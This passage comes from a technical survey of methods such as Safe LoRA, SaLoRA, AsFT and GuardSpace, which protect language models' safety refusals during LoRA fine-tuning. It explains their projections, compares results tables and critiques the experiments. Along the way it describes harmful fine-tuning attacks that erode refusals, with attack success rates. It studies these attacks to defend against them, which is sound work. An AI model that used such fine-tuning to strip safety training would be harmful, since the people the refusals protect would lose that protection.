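Guo and colleagues instead look for the adapter parameters on which safe answers depend. They use 500 examples, which pair harmful prompts with refusals and harmless prompts with helpful answers. For each example they compute g, the gradient of the answer's log-probability with respect to all the parameters of one layer's adapter, then average ggᵀ over the examples. This matrix, the empirical Fisher information, plays the role for parameters that the covariance plays for inputs. Its eigenvectors with large eigenvalues are directions in which a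 small step changes the probability of the safe answers a lot. The top eigenvectors, which account for 90% of the sum of the eigenvalues, become the columns of V, and SafeAnchor replaces each task gradient h by h − VVᵀh. After every domain it recomputes the directions and merges them with the old ones.

On average, about eight directions per layer were enough, out of 131,072 parameters for a rank-16 adapter on a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, so this projection removes only a small part of the parameter space. But it is weaker than a projection on inputs, because it keeps the safe answers fixed only for small steps and only in the directions it includes. SafeAnchor therefore adds a loss term that penalizes changes in the model's output on the 500 examples. It also tests the model on 200 harmful prompts after each domain, and briefly retrains it on safety data if the refusal rate has dropped by more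 than 5%.

The safety score in these experiments is an average of three tests: how often the model refuses harmful requests, how truthful its answers are, and how free they are of social bias. It is therefore broader than a harmfulness score, and higher is better. Llama-2-7B-Chat had these scores after the medical, legal and programming data:

| Method | Safety | New domains |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 91.4 | 38.2 |
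| Plain LoRA | 43.6 | 62.7 |
| O-LoRA | 48.7 | 60.1 |
| SafeGrad, which removes the part of each gradient that conflicts with safety | 67.4 | 59.2 |
| SafeAnchor | 85.2 | 61.4 |

With plain LoRA, safety fell 13 points in the first domain, 17 in the second and 18 in the third. After two more domains, finance and science, safety was 24.9, compared with 81.6 for SafeAnchor.

Most of the safety gain comes from the projection. In its strict form, without the safeguards, it raised safety to 79.6 but lowered the score on the new domains to 58.3. Guo and colleagues then let part of the blocked gradient through in layers where the safe answers are less sensitive, and the new-domain score recovered to 60.8. Safety also rose, to 82.4. This is odd, because the relaxed version permits more of the changes the projection is meant to prevent. They warn that a longer sequence of domains could use up the free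 directions, but there was no sign of this over five domains. SafeAnchor's score on the new domains fell to 58.9 by the fifth, but plain LoRA, which has no such limit, fell to 57.8.

Directions taken from the layer's inputs can help protect refusals too. Kim, Won and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, rewrite each weight matrix in the coordinates given by the eigenvectors of HHᵀ, where H holds the layer's inputs on harmful prompts and their refusals. They then freeze the 10% of entries that matter most for safety. A safety-trained Llama 2 (7B) fine-tuned this way had an average score of 14.67 under four kinds of attack (lower is safer). Freezing entries in the original coordinates instead gave 33.95 with 10% frozen and 18.43 with 50% frozen. Freezing single entries still lets the rest of a coordinate's column change, so the layer's outputs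 on harmful prompts can shift.

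## Safe LoRA and SaLoRA: projecting adapters with safety directions

Safe LoRA and SaLoRA are two ways to keep a chat model's refusals when a developer trains a LoRA adapter on a new task. A null-space projector multiplies the adapter on the right, giving BAP, so the adapter ignores inputs in the protected span. Safe LoRA and SaLoRA multiply it on the left by a matrix L, giving LBA. The layer's output at an input x is then

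Wx + L(BAx)

The adapter can change the output for any input, including a harmful prompt, but only in the directions L allows. Safe LoRA and SaLoRA choose L in nearly opposite ways.

### Safe LoRA: staying inside the alignment difference

Developers of open models often publish a base model, which only predicts the next token, along with the chat model they make from it by instruction and safety training. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, use the difference between the two as a guide to safe updates. Their method runs after fine-tuning and treats each layer separately:

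1. Compute the alignment difference V = W_aligned − W_unaligned.
2. Build the projector onto the column space of V, which consists of the output directions that alignment training changed: L = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.
3. Compute the similarity between the adapter and its projected version, ⟨BA, LBA⟩ / (‖BA‖ ‖LBA‖), where ⟨ , ⟩ is the inner product of two matrices.
4. Replace BA with LBA if the similarity is below a threshold, and leave the adapter alone otherwise.

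If L is an exact projector, the similarity equals ‖LBA‖/‖BA‖, the fraction of the adapter's size that remains after projection. With a threshold of 0.35, Safe LoRA then replaces only adapters that would lose more than 65% of their size. The developer can instead fix the number of layers to project and choose those with the lowest similarity.

Safe LoRA needs no data and no further training, but it does need the weights of both the base model and the chat model. If the base model is unavailable, the developer can fine-tune the chat model on a few harmful examples and use the result in its place, with nearly the same results.

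The exact formula doesn't work well for a square V, and the attention matrices that Hsu and colleagues adapted in Llama 2 (7B) are square. If V is invertible, the formula gives the identity matrix, which changes nothing, and if V isn't invertible, the inverse of VᵀV doesn't exist. The matrix they computed did remove something, because the harmfulness rating after training on purely harmful data was 1.18 with it and 4.66 without projection. Rounding errors in the inverse may therefore have helped determine which directions the projection kept.

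Most of their experiments use a faster substitute:

L_fast = VVᵀ / ‖V‖

L_fast takes 0.0086 seconds to compute on an NVIDIA H100 chip, compared with 2.17 seconds for the exact version. It multiplies the adapter's component along each output direction of V by σ²/‖V‖, where σ is V's singular value for that direction, so it isn't a projector. Components along directions with small σ almost vanish. No factor can exceed ‖V‖, so if alignment training changed the weights only slightly, L_fast shrinks the whole adapter. The similarity test can't detect this shrinkage because it compares only directions.

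### How well Safe LoRA worked

Hsu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on three datasets. They measured safety with Qi and colleagues' harmfulness rating, from 1 to 5, and an attack success rate that counts every answer without a refusal phrase as a success. They measured task performance with MT-Bench, which rates chat quality from 1 to 10, or, for summaries, by word overlap with a reference summary.

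| Fine-tuning data | Method | Harmfulness rating | Attack success | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original model | 1.058 | 3.03% | 6.31 (summaries: 34%) |
| 100 harmful examples | LoRA | 4.66 | 95.76% | 4.54 |
| 100 harmful examples | Safe LoRA | 1.055 | 3.03% | 6.34 |
| 1,000 summaries and 100 harmful examples | LoRA | 2.63 | 45.45% | 50.66% |
| 1,000 summaries and 100 harmful examples | Safe LoRA | 1.297 | 8.79% | 49.79% |
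| Alpaca, about 50,000 harmless examples | LoRA | 2.25 | 86.67% | 5.06 |
| Alpaca, about 50,000 harmless examples | Safe LoRA | 1.09 | 6.67% | 5.62 |

For the purely harmful data, Safe LoRA projected every layer, and the result almost exactly matched the original model on all three measures. We would expect the same result if the projection deleted nearly the whole adapter. That is good when the data contains nothing worth learning, but it doesn't show that the alignment difference separates harmful changes from useful ones.

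The summary data is a better test. With a threshold of 0.35, Safe LoRA projected seven adapters, about 11% of the total, which restored most of the model's safety and kept nearly all of its new skill. Other models benefited less. Llama-3-8B-Instruct needed projection in about 35% of its layers, and its harmfulness rating fell from 1.65 to 1.268. Mixing a few safe examples into the training data instead lowered the rating to 1.236. On Gemma, the rating fell from 3.80 to 2.21 and attack success from 93% to 32%, but the summary score dropped 3.5 points.

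Hsu and colleagues also raised the share of harmful data from 10% to 30% and 50%. Safe LoRA kept the rating between 1.2 and 1.3, while plain LoRA reached 3.92. But they projected more layers as the share rose (7, 18 and 34), and a company that fine-tunes models on customers' data doesn't know that share in advance. The ratings are also noisy. Plain LoRA's was 1.53 with 10% harmful data and 2.63 in the main experiment, which used almost the same mixture, so differences of a few tenths between methods mean little.

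### SaLoRA: staying away from the features of safe answers

*SaLoRA* (Li, Si et al., 2025) builds L from the layer's outputs instead of from a difference between weights. The team first trained simple classifiers on the internal vectors of Llama-2-7B-Chat to tell harmful prompts with refusals from harmless exchanges. After LoRA fine-tuning, these classifiers lost more than 10% of their accuracy at every layer. The team concluded that fine-tuning moves the features that trigger a refusal, so the model no longer refuses.

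They also offer a theoretical reason why harmless data can do this. If harmless prompts activate the part of the weights responsible for safety, the training gradient overlaps with that part by at least a certain amount. The result shows that training changes the safety-related weights, but not that this weakens refusals.

SaLoRA takes about 300 harmful prompts with safe responses and collects the layer's inputs on them as the columns of X_h. The outputs are then WX_h. The 32 directions that these outputs use most become the columns of a matrix U, and

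L = I − UUᵀ

removes them from everything the adapter writes. L stays fixed during training. Since UᵀL = 0,

Uᵀ(Wx + LBAx) = UᵀWx

for every input x. The output's component along the 32 directions stays the same even for harmful prompts that no one sampled, a coverage that a null-space projector doesn't offer. But the output can still change in all the other directions, of which a layer with 4,096 outputs has 4,064. The next layer then receives a different input, so its own component along its protected directions can change too. Wang and colleagues' proof for updates in many layers needs each layer's whole output to stay the same, so it doesn't cover SaLoRA.

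The matrix L also removes part of the gradient, which makes training harder. With LoRA's usual starting point, SaLoRA did worse than plain LoRA on commonsense questions. Li and colleagues therefore start the adapter from weights that matter for the new task:

1. They collect the layer's inputs X_t on a sample of the new task's data and find the 32 directions that the outputs WX_t use most, which form the columns of U_t.
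2. They take the r strongest components of W, written as ŪS̄V̄ᵀ, where Ū holds output directions, V̄ input directions and the diagonal matrix S̄ their strengths.
3. They set B₀ = U_tU_tᵀŪ√S̄ and A₀ = √S̄V̄ᵀ. This keeps only the part of those components that writes to the task's output directions, and divides the strengths evenly between the two matrices.
4. They replace the frozen weights W by W − LB₀A₀.

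The layer's weights during training are therefore W + L(BA − B₀A₀), which equal W at the start. Preparation took about 7 minutes and training took about 3 hours. The saved adapter is twice the usual size because the developer must also store the starting matrices.

For the main safety test, Li and colleagues fine-tuned four models on the harmless Alpaca data. They used 70% of the prompts in AdvBench, a standard collection of harmful prompts, to build L and the other 30% for testing. The table shows, for rank-16 adapters, the share of answers that the classifier Llama Guard 3 flagged as unsafe.

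| Model | Before fine-tuning | LoRA | Safe LoRA | SaLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 0.0% | 23.7% | 15.7% | 3.5% |
| Llama-2-13B-Chat | 0.0% | 15.7% | 10.1% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.4% | 11.7% | 8.5% | 2.9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 47.8% | 82.5% | 63.0% | 31.7% |

Mistral became safer after fine-tuning with SaLoRA than it was before, so SaLoRA must do something besides preserving existing behavior. Li and colleagues guess that fine-tuning weakens other features and leaves the safety features relatively stronger, but they did not test this. The training and test prompts come from the same collection, so the results don't show how well 300 prompts protect against unfamiliar kinds of requests. When an attack appended an optimized string to the AdvBench prompts, Llama 3.1 fine-tuned with SaLoRA had an unsafe rate close to the original model's.

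SaLoRA lowered the unsafe rate without making the model worse at its new task. On eight sets of commonsense questions, Llama-2-7B-Chat averaged 62.9% with SaLoRA and 59.2% with plain LoRA at rank 16. Its unsafe rate was 0.0% with SaLoRA and 7.8% with LoRA. More than half of the accuracy gain came from one test, HellaSwag.

### Why opposite restrictions can both help

Safe LoRA keeps an adapter inside a safety-related subspace, while SaLoRA keeps it outside one. The two rules are compatible because the subspaces differ. Safe LoRA uses the alignment difference V, the difference between the aligned and base weights, which shows where alignment training changed the layer's output. SaLoRA uses WX_h, the aligned layer's output on harmful prompts, much of which the base model may already have produced.

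For example, a layer might have two inputs and three outputs, and harmful prompts might reach it as (1,0). Suppose its weights have these rows:

- W_unaligned: (0,0), (0,0), (0,1)
- W_aligned: (2,0), (0,1), (0,1)
- V: (2,0), (0,1), (0,0)

The columns of V span the first two output coordinates, so Safe LoRA's exact projector keeps those two and sets the third to zero. The aligned model's output on a harmful prompt is (2,0,0), so SaLoRA sets the first coordinate to zero and keeps the other two.

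Suppose that a large first output makes the later layers refuse and a large third output makes them comply, so that the first output minus the third measures the strength of the refusal. It starts at 2. Fine-tuning then produces an adapter that adds (−1,1,1) to the output on harmful prompts, and the strength falls to 0. After Safe LoRA's projection the adapter adds (−1,1,0), and after SaLoRA's it adds (0,1,1). The strength is 1 in both cases, since each method removes a different half of the damage. (The similarity is 0.82 here, so Safe LoRA would project this layer only if the threshold were higher than that.)

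Each method can also miss a harmful adapter entirely. An adapter that adds (−2,0,0) cancels what alignment training did for harmful prompts. SaLoRA blocks it, but Safe LoRA's projector leaves it unchanged because a subspace that contains V also contains −V. An adapter that adds (0,0,2) is just as harmful. Safe LoRA's projector removes it, but SaLoRA lets it through.

### AsFT: a penalty on leaving the alignment direction

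Safe LoRA's weakness matters most if harmful fine-tuning moves the weights straight back toward the base model. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) report in *AsFT* that it moves them almost at right angles to the alignment difference. They fine-tuned Llama 2 (7B) on 10 to 500 harmful examples and found an average cosine similarity of 0.0006 between the weight change and the alignment difference, compared with 0.0085 for a random direction. These figures are weak evidence, though, because almost any two directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with millions of dimensions.

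A second experiment is more informative. The team moved the weights of three models by increasing amounts along each direction and measured how far they could go before safety failed:

| Direction | Llama 2 | Qwen2 | Gemma 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment difference | 0.1287 | 0.6594 | 0.3069 |
| Harmful fine-tuning | 0.0099 | 0.0149 | 0.0046 |

The models tolerated changes 13 to 67 times as large along the alignment difference as along the harmful direction. Yang and colleagues call this shape a "narrow safety basin". They infer that updates perpendicular to the alignment difference break safety fastest. The experiment only partly supports this. They obtained the harmful direction by training on harmful data, so it naturally damages safety quickly. Nearly every other direction is also perpendicular to the alignment difference, yet they note that moderate changes in random directions leave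 safety intact.

AsFT adds a penalty to the training loss:

λ‖(I − L)BA‖²

Here L is the exact projector from Safe LoRA, with the same problem for square matrices, and λ is usually 1. The penalty applies to every layer throughout training, so there is no threshold and no layer suddenly loses part of its adapter. When the team penalized the component along the alignment difference instead, harmfulness stayed high at every value of λ. This suggests the direction matters, though the result would be the same if the adapters had little of that component to begin with. A penalty on the adapter's total size would be a useful control, but they don't compare against one.

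The next table gives the harmfulness score after training on 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful. The four tasks are sentiment classification, news classification, grade-school math and general instructions.

| Experiment | Measure | LoRA | Safe LoRA | AsFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, average of four tasks | Harmfulness | 35.5% | 14.5% | 6.9% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, average of four tasks | Task accuracy | 63.1% | 62.2% | 65.6% |
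| News classification, average of four models | Harmfulness | 43.1% | 12.2% | 7.6% |
| News classification, average of four models | Task accuracy | 88.3% | 84.8% | 87.8% |

AsFT's advantage over Safe LoRA depends on the amount of harmful data. In the news task on Llama 2, Safe LoRA was slightly safer with 5% harmful examples (1.6% against AsFT's 2.0%) and with 15% (4.2% against 6.8%). With 20%, Safe LoRA's score rose to 20.0%, while AsFT's was 6.0%. That one case accounts for most of the difference in their averages.

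Yang and colleagues also tried a version for models without a published base model. It uses harmful data to find the harmful directions and keeps the training updates perpendicular to them. On the news task, averaged over five training set sizes, this version lowered the harmfulness score from 14.8% to 9.0%, while the original AsFT lowered it to 3.2%. Zhang and colleagues later used AsFT as the main baseline for evaluating GuardSpace.

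### S3LoRA: no base model

Ao and Rumchurn (2025), in *S3LoRA*, object to methods that need both a base model and a chat model, because many developers publish only one. Further training also moves a model away from this pair, so the alignment difference the pair defines may no longer describe the new model, such as a medical model made from the chat model.

Their method uses only the adapter. For each layer, they compute the largest singular value of a normalized version of BA and divide it by the sum of the largest few. A high ratio means the adapter concentrates its change in one direction, which they take as a sign of instability. They then set the adapters to zero in the ten layers with the highest ratios. They also multiply all the singular values by a common factor to restore information about the adapter's size, but this factor cancels in the ratio and has almost no effect on which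 layers they choose.

After Llama-2-7B-Chat was fine-tuned on Alpaca, attack success was 25.31% with plain LoRA, 7.54% with Safe LoRA and 4.75% with S3LoRA. The S3LoRA paper is mainly about agents that plan a series of steps, and there the evidence is weaker. On the planning data, attack success was 3.65% before fine-tuning and 2.36% after plain LoRA, so by this measure fine-tuning had not reduced safety. S3LoRA lowered attack success further, to 1.23%.

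### CSULoRA: shrinking instead of deleting

*CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) uses the alignment difference on both sides of the adapter. It keeps only V's strongest directions, enough to account for 95% of its total squared size, which avoids the problem that the exact projector can equal the identity. P_L projects onto the output directions and P_R onto the input directions. Together they split the update D = BA into four blocks: P_LDP_R, which lies inside the alignment difference on both sides, two blocks inside it on one side only, and one outside it on both.

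CSULoRA keeps P_LDP_R unchanged and divides each of the other blocks by 1 + E/E_ref, where E is the block's squared size and E_ref is the squared size of P_LDP_R plus 5% of the squared size of the whole update. Small blocks barely change, while a block that contains the entire update has E/E_ref = 20 and shrinks to about 5% of its size. The method has no threshold to tune, and a final step compresses the result back to the adapter's original rank.

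They tested it on 20,000 training examples, 5% of them unsafe, and ran Safe LoRA and SaLoRA on the same data. The table shows attack success on AdvBench, with the score for following detailed instructions in brackets. A pattern-matching program counts an attack as successful if the answer contains no recognized refusal.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Gemma-3-4B-it |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2.69% (73.57%) | 2.50% (76.50%) |
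| LoRA | 60.58% (82.96%) | 48.85% (84.42%) |
| Safe LoRA | 62.12% (80.89%) | 4.04% (85.06%) |
| SaLoRA | 40.58% (81.59%) | 54.62% (85.00%) |
| CSULoRA | 1.73% (79.20%) | 1.35% (85.78%) |

Safe LoRA worked on Gemma but failed on Llama, while SaLoRA helped somewhat on Llama but not on Gemma. These runs used Safe LoRA's default threshold of 0.5. At 0.35, the value that worked in Hsu and colleagues' summary experiment, Safe LoRA projected so few layers that the result barely differed from plain LoRA. SaLoRA had only 64 safety examples instead of about 300, and its original safety test used harmless training data. A developer could probably improve both methods by tuning them for each model, but would need a reliable safety test.

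CSULoRA's results come from two small models and a single random seed. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues describe the subspace as a proxy that may include changes unrelated to safety, and they claim no formal guarantee of safe behavior.

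## GuardSpace: a null space built from harmful prompts

GuardSpace, which Zhang and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2026, applies the kind of projector used in AlphaEdit to a LoRA adapter, with harmful prompts as the preservation set. It derives both the projector and the adapter's initial weights from the covariance of a layer's inputs on those prompts.

### Starting from weights that harmful prompts barely use

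Like LoRA-Null, GuardSpace splits off part of the existing weights and trains that. Zhang and colleagues run harmful prompts through the chat model, collect a layer's input vectors at every token position as the columns of X, and compute C = XXᵀ. They then take the singular value decomposition

WC = UΣVᵀ

This writes WC as a sum of simple components, each with an output direction, an input direction and a strength (its singular value). Multiplying W by C gives more weight to the input directions that harmful prompts use heavily, so components with small singular values usually contribute little to the layer's output on those prompts. Multiplying by C⁻¹ afterwards removes the weighting and recovers the original matrix:

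W = UΣ(VᵀC⁻¹)

The 128 weakest components become the starting adapter, with B₀ = Uᵣ√Σᵣ and A₀ = √ΣᵣVᵣᵀC⁻¹, where the subscript r marks the parts for those components. If C has no inverse, GuardSpace adds a small positive number to each diagonal entry of C until it has one.

Zhang and colleagues call the strong components safety-relevant and the weak ones safety-irrelevant. But harmful prompts are also English sentences, so the strong components include much of what the model needs to read any English. *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe et al., 2026) found that safety is highly entangled with a model's general learning components. The projector only requires that harmful prompts leave some input directions unused, so it doesn't depend on separating safety from general learning.

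### Why the output on sampled prompts stays the same

The projector P comes from the eigenvectors of C with eigenvalue zero, so PX = 0. GuardSpace freezes W′ = W − B₀A₀P and trains A and B in W′ + BAP. At the start of training this sum is exactly W. After training, for any A and B,

(W′ + BAP)X = W′X = WX − B₀A₀PX = WX

In the three-dimensional example, let the harmful prompts reach the layer as (1,0,0) and (1,1,0), and let W be the identity matrix. Both inputs have a zero third coordinate, so the weakest component is the matrix with a 1 in the bottom right corner and zeros elsewhere. GuardSpace freezes the rest and trains an adapter that can change only the third column. The outputs for both prompts remain (1,0,0) and (1,1,0). The output for an unsampled harmful prompt at (1,0,0.1) shifts by a tenth of the change in that column.

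The projector also limits what the model can learn from harmful training examples. At each token position, the gradients for A and B are proportional to Px, the part of the input outside the protected span. If a harmful request lies entirely inside the span, its positions contribute nothing to these gradients. The tokens of the compliant answer still contribute, because they are different inputs.

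The guarantee therefore covers only the first token of the answer. X comes from prompts, so with an exact projector on every adapted matrix, the model assigns that token the same probabilities as before. From the second token on, the input also includes the model's own output, which the adapter may act on. The guarantee may still be enough in practice if a refusal depends mostly on its opening words.

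### Results on Llama 2

Zhang and colleagues used 520 prompts from AdvBench for the initialization and 520 from a second collection for the projector. They call the second collection RealToxicityPrompts, a set of sentence beginnings from the web, but their citation and link lead to SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that a model should refuse. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to know which one they used.

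Each fine-tuning set had 1,000 examples, 10% of them harmful. The test prompts for the harmfulness score come from a different collection, BeaverTails. SABT, a competing method, penalizes changes to the first few tokens of an answer and adds examples in which the model recovers from an unsafe start. Each cell gives the harmfulness score, then the task score, both in percent.

| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Sentiment | News | Math (GSM8K) | Summaries | Average |
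|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 4.4 / 26.3 | 4.4 / 66.3 | 4.4 / 13.0 | 4.4 / 32.9 | 4.4 / 34.6 |
| LoRA | 48.0 / 94.5 | 17.6 / 84.3 | 56.0 / 23.8 | 50.8 / 48.2 | 43.1 / 62.7 |
| Safe LoRA | 11.2 / 89.2 | 5.6 / 81.2 | 36.0 / 23.6 | 18.4 / 47.4 | 17.8 / 60.4 |
| AsFT | 6.0 / 93.3 | 4.0 / 84.3 | 14.4 / 26.0 | 8.0 / 47.5 | 8.1 / 62.8 |
| SABT | 7.2 / 91.7 | 14.0 / 80.7 | 4.0 / 21.8 | 6.0 / 48.4 | 7.8 / 60.7 |
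| GuardSpace | 1.2 / 95.6 | 2.4 / 85.6 | 3.6 / 28.0 | 3.6 / 48.2 | 2.7 / 64.4 |

The 2025 preprint left out the summaries and covered three tasks. On average, GuardSpace had 2.40% harmfulness and 69.75% accuracy, compared with 8.13% and 67.87% for AsFT and 40.53% and 67.53% for LoRA. The original chat model's harmfulness score was 2.4% in the preprint but 4.4% in the published paper, while the fine-tuned models' scores stayed the same. As a result, GuardSpace matched the original model's safety in the preprint and exceeded it in the published paper.

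Nearly all the harmfulness scores are multiples of 0.4 points, which suggests a test set of 250 prompts. If so, the original model gave 11 unsafe answers and the models fine-tuned with GuardSpace gave 3 to 9, depending on the task. That difference could easily be chance, and a method that only preserves behavior has no obvious way to improve on the original model. The gap between GuardSpace and LoRA is far too large to be chance.

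The accuracy gains are harder to interpret because GuardSpace's adapters have rank 128 and the baselines' have rank 8. The extra trainable parameters may explain why a restricted adapter learned slightly more than an unrestricted one. The baselines might also have behaved differently at rank 128. SaLoRA is missing from the comparison because Zhang and colleagues could not get it to work as well as any of the other methods in their setup.

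### Four other models

The team repeated the math experiment on four other chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each cell again shows harmfulness, then accuracy.

| GSM8K | Qwen-2 (7B) | Gemma-2 (9B) | Mistral (7B) | Llama 3.1 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 4.8 / 49.0 | 2.0 / 77.2 | 10.4 / 31.6 | 9.6 / 57.4 |
| LoRA | 30.0 / 66.4 | 50.0 / 69.8 | 60.0 / 40.6 | 74.0 / 66.4 |
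| Safe examples added to the data | 7.2 / 63.0 | 2.8 / 76.2 | 22.8 / 41.8 | 57.2 / 68.6 |
| Safe LoRA | 10.4 / 50.4 | 6.0 / 77.0 | 12.0 / 45.4 | 18.4 / 68.2 |
| AsFT | 7.2 / 63.4 | 4.8 / 74.2 | 19.6 / 43.0 | 21.2 / 69.4 |
| GuardSpace | 3.2 / 65.4 | 2.8 / 70.2 | 12.4 / 49.0 | 12.0 / 73.8 |

Fine-tuning with GuardSpace kept the harmfulness of all four models within 2.4 points of their original levels, and no other method did this. Mistral and Llama 3.1 gave unsafe answers about a tenth of the time both before and after fine-tuning, since a projector can only keep the refusals that a model already has.

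Every fine-tuning method made Gemma-2 worse at math, so a developer would have done better not to fine-tune it on this task. Mixing a few safe examples into the data gave the same harmfulness as GuardSpace with six points more accuracy. When Qwen-2, Gemma-2 and Mistral were fine-tuned on news classification, harmfulness averaged 6.7% with GuardSpace, 15.3% with AsFT and 45.3% with LoRA, at almost the same accuracy.

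### More harmful data

The next table shows the harmfulness score of Llama-2-7B-Chat after training on GSM8K with a rising share of unsafe examples.

| Method | 0% | 5% | 10% | 15% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 8.8 | 40.8 | 56.0 | 34.0 | 60.0 |
| Safe LoRA | 8.8 | 22.8 | 36.0 | 33.2 | 40.8 |
| AsFT | 2.4 | 7.2 | 14.4 | 15.8 | 20.8 |
| GuardSpace | 2.8 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 2.8 | 2.4 |

With 20% unsafe examples, GuardSpace scored 2.40% and plain LoRA 60.00%. LoRA scored only 34.0% with 15% unsafe examples, which shows how much these scores vary from run to run, but GuardSpace's scores show no trend. This is expected from the algebra if the harmful training requests lie mostly inside the protected span. With 20% unsafe examples, GuardSpace's accuracy was 24.4%, about the same as LoRA's 24.6%, so its safety doesn't come from failing to learn. The unsafe examples came from a fixed collection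 and were not chosen to get around the projector.

### The projector does most of the work

Zhang and colleagues removed each part in turn, on two models and two tasks (harmfulness, then accuracy):

| Version | Llama 2, math | Llama 2, news | Mistral, math | Mistral, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither part (LoRA) | 56.0 / 23.8 | 17.6 / 64.7 | 60.0 / 40.6 | 54.8 / 87.1 |
| Projector only | 5.2 / 26.2 | 6.0 / 67.3 | 14.8 / 43.6 | 16.4 / 86.6 |
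| Initialization only | 52.0 / 28.6 | 58.8 / 91.7 | 61.6 / 50.8 | 57.6 / 90.2 |
| Both (GuardSpace) | 3.6 / 28.0 | 2.4 / 85.6 | 12.4 / 49.0 | 11.6 / 88.3 |

Without the projector, harmfulness on the math task is 52.0%, and without the initialization it is 5.2%. The initialization alone protects nothing. On the news task it left Llama 2 much less safe than plain LoRA did, possibly because the adapter learned more of everything, including the harmful examples. Its main benefit is accuracy. When the team added it to the projector, harmfulness also fell by 1.6 to 4.8 points, which is 4 to 12 answers out of 250. (LoRA's accuracy of 64.7% on the news task contradicts the 84.3% in the main results. The preprint gives 64.7% for the model before fine-tuning, so this is probably a copying error.)

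The team also replaced P with a random projector. Attack success on HEx-PHI, another set of harmful instructions, was then close to 100% from the first training epoch to the last. It stayed near zero with the real projector, and with no projector it passed 20% only after six or seven epochs. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the structure of the null space provides the protection. But removing random directions from an update shouldn't make a model lose its refusals faster than removing none, so the random projector must have changed something else, such as the size of the updates. A projector built from 520 harmless prompts would be a more useful control, because it would test whether the protection depends on harmful content or just on covering the directions that ordinary requests use.

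Some evidence supports the second possibility. After training on sentiment classification, Llama 2 with GuardSpace scored 45.8% on the MMLU exam questions, close to the original model's 46.1%, while LoRA scored 42.5% and AsFT 40.5%. The preservation set contained no exam questions. Harmful prompts seem to share enough directions with other English text that protecting those directions also preserves a good deal of general knowledge.

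### How many prompts, and which

Harmfulness after fine-tuning on the math task was 24.8% when the projector was built from 120 harmful prompts. It was 4.4% with 220 prompts, 5.2% with 320, 4.0% with 420 and 3.6% with 520. Accuracy stayed between 26.8% and 28.2% across all five sample sizes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that 200 to 300 prompts are enough.

The number of prompts needed probably depends on the width of the layer. Llama 2's attention matrices have 4,096 input dimensions. If each prompt supplies about 20 independent vectors, 120 prompts cover at most 2,400 dimensions, which leaves many directions in which unfamiliar harmful prompts can differ. With 220 prompts, the sample can cover all 4,096. If this explanation is right, a model with wider layers would need more prompts. Another explanation is that 120 prompts are too few to cover the range of harmful topics, and the experiment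 can't distinguish between the two.

The choice of prompt collection mattered less than the number of prompts. Projectors built from AdvBench, OR-Bench, the supposed RealToxicityPrompts and a mixture of the three all gave lower harmfulness than AsFT. In a stricter test, Zhang and colleagues built the projector from 520 ToxiGen prompts about gender, race, nationality and religion, then tested the model on 340 prompts about disability. Harmfulness was 0.59%, the same as before fine-tuning, compared with 3.82% for AsFT and 34.41% for LoRA. They present this as evidence of robustness to unseen attack families, but every prompt comes from one collection of toxic statements about groups of people, so the experiment doesn't test whether a projector built from hate speech would protect against requests for weapons.

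Results on other prompt collections are mixed. On HEx-PHI, GuardSpace's harmfulness score was 18.8%, worse than AsFT's 12.7% and the original model's 15.2%. Attack success on the same prompts was 3.3% for GuardSpace, 13.6% for AsFT and 1.5% for the original model. The gap between the original model's two scores suggests that the harmfulness classifier probably flags some refusals, so attack success seems the better measure here. Averaged over HEx-PHI, OR-Bench and ToxiGen, GuardSpace's attack success was 5.6%, against 22.7% for AsFT and 79.0% for LoRA.

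### Which eigenvalues count as zero

As with AlphaEdit, there may be no eigenvalues of exactly zero. 520 prompts can fill 4,096 dimensions if each supplies eight independent vectors, and a typical request has more than eight tokens. (The first layer is an exception, because a repeated word always gives the same vector there.) With no zero eigenvalues, an exact projector would be zero and the adapter could learn nothing, but Llama 2's math accuracy rose from 13.0% to 28.0%. The second feed-forward matrices, with 11,008 inputs, might keep some completely unused directions. If GuardSpace adapts the attention matrices, as the baselines do, its code almost certainly counts some small eigenvalues as zero.

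The published paper gives no threshold and no link to code, which is a serious omission because much depends on the threshold. By comparison, *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (2025), which uses the projector to protect general abilities during safety training, sets its threshold at 0.0005.

Two measurements show that fine-tuning with GuardSpace still changes how the model handles harmful prompts. On 180 BeaverTails prompts outside the sample, the average distance between the internal vectors of the original and the fine-tuned model was 1.74 with GuardSpace and 9.71 with LoRA. Harmfulness also rose sharply when the adapter started from 1,024 components instead of 128 to 512. Zhang and colleagues think the larger adapter takes in weights that matter for safety. Yet in another of their tests, deleting the 1,024 weakest components left attack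 success on HEx-PHI at about 5% or less. An exact projector would also prevent an adapter of any rank from affecting the sampled prompts. Leakage or the shift on unsampled prompts explains the rise better, since a larger adapter can do more damage through either.

Measuring ‖BAPX‖ on the 520 prompts after training would show how much leaks. This would take little compute compared with the rest of the preparation, which takes 17 minutes on one GPU for Llama 2 and up to 24 minutes on two GPUs for the other models.

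### Blocking the training signal

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Immunity*, also build a null space from harmful examples, but they use it to stop those examples from training the model. Their setting is a developer who publishes a model's weights and keeps one small component fixed. They place that component after the last block. For a token vector h, it computes

s = ‖Vᵀh‖²

where the columns of V span the directions that the harmful sample doesn't use, and multiplies h by s. A second component then divides by s, so the model's output stays as it was.

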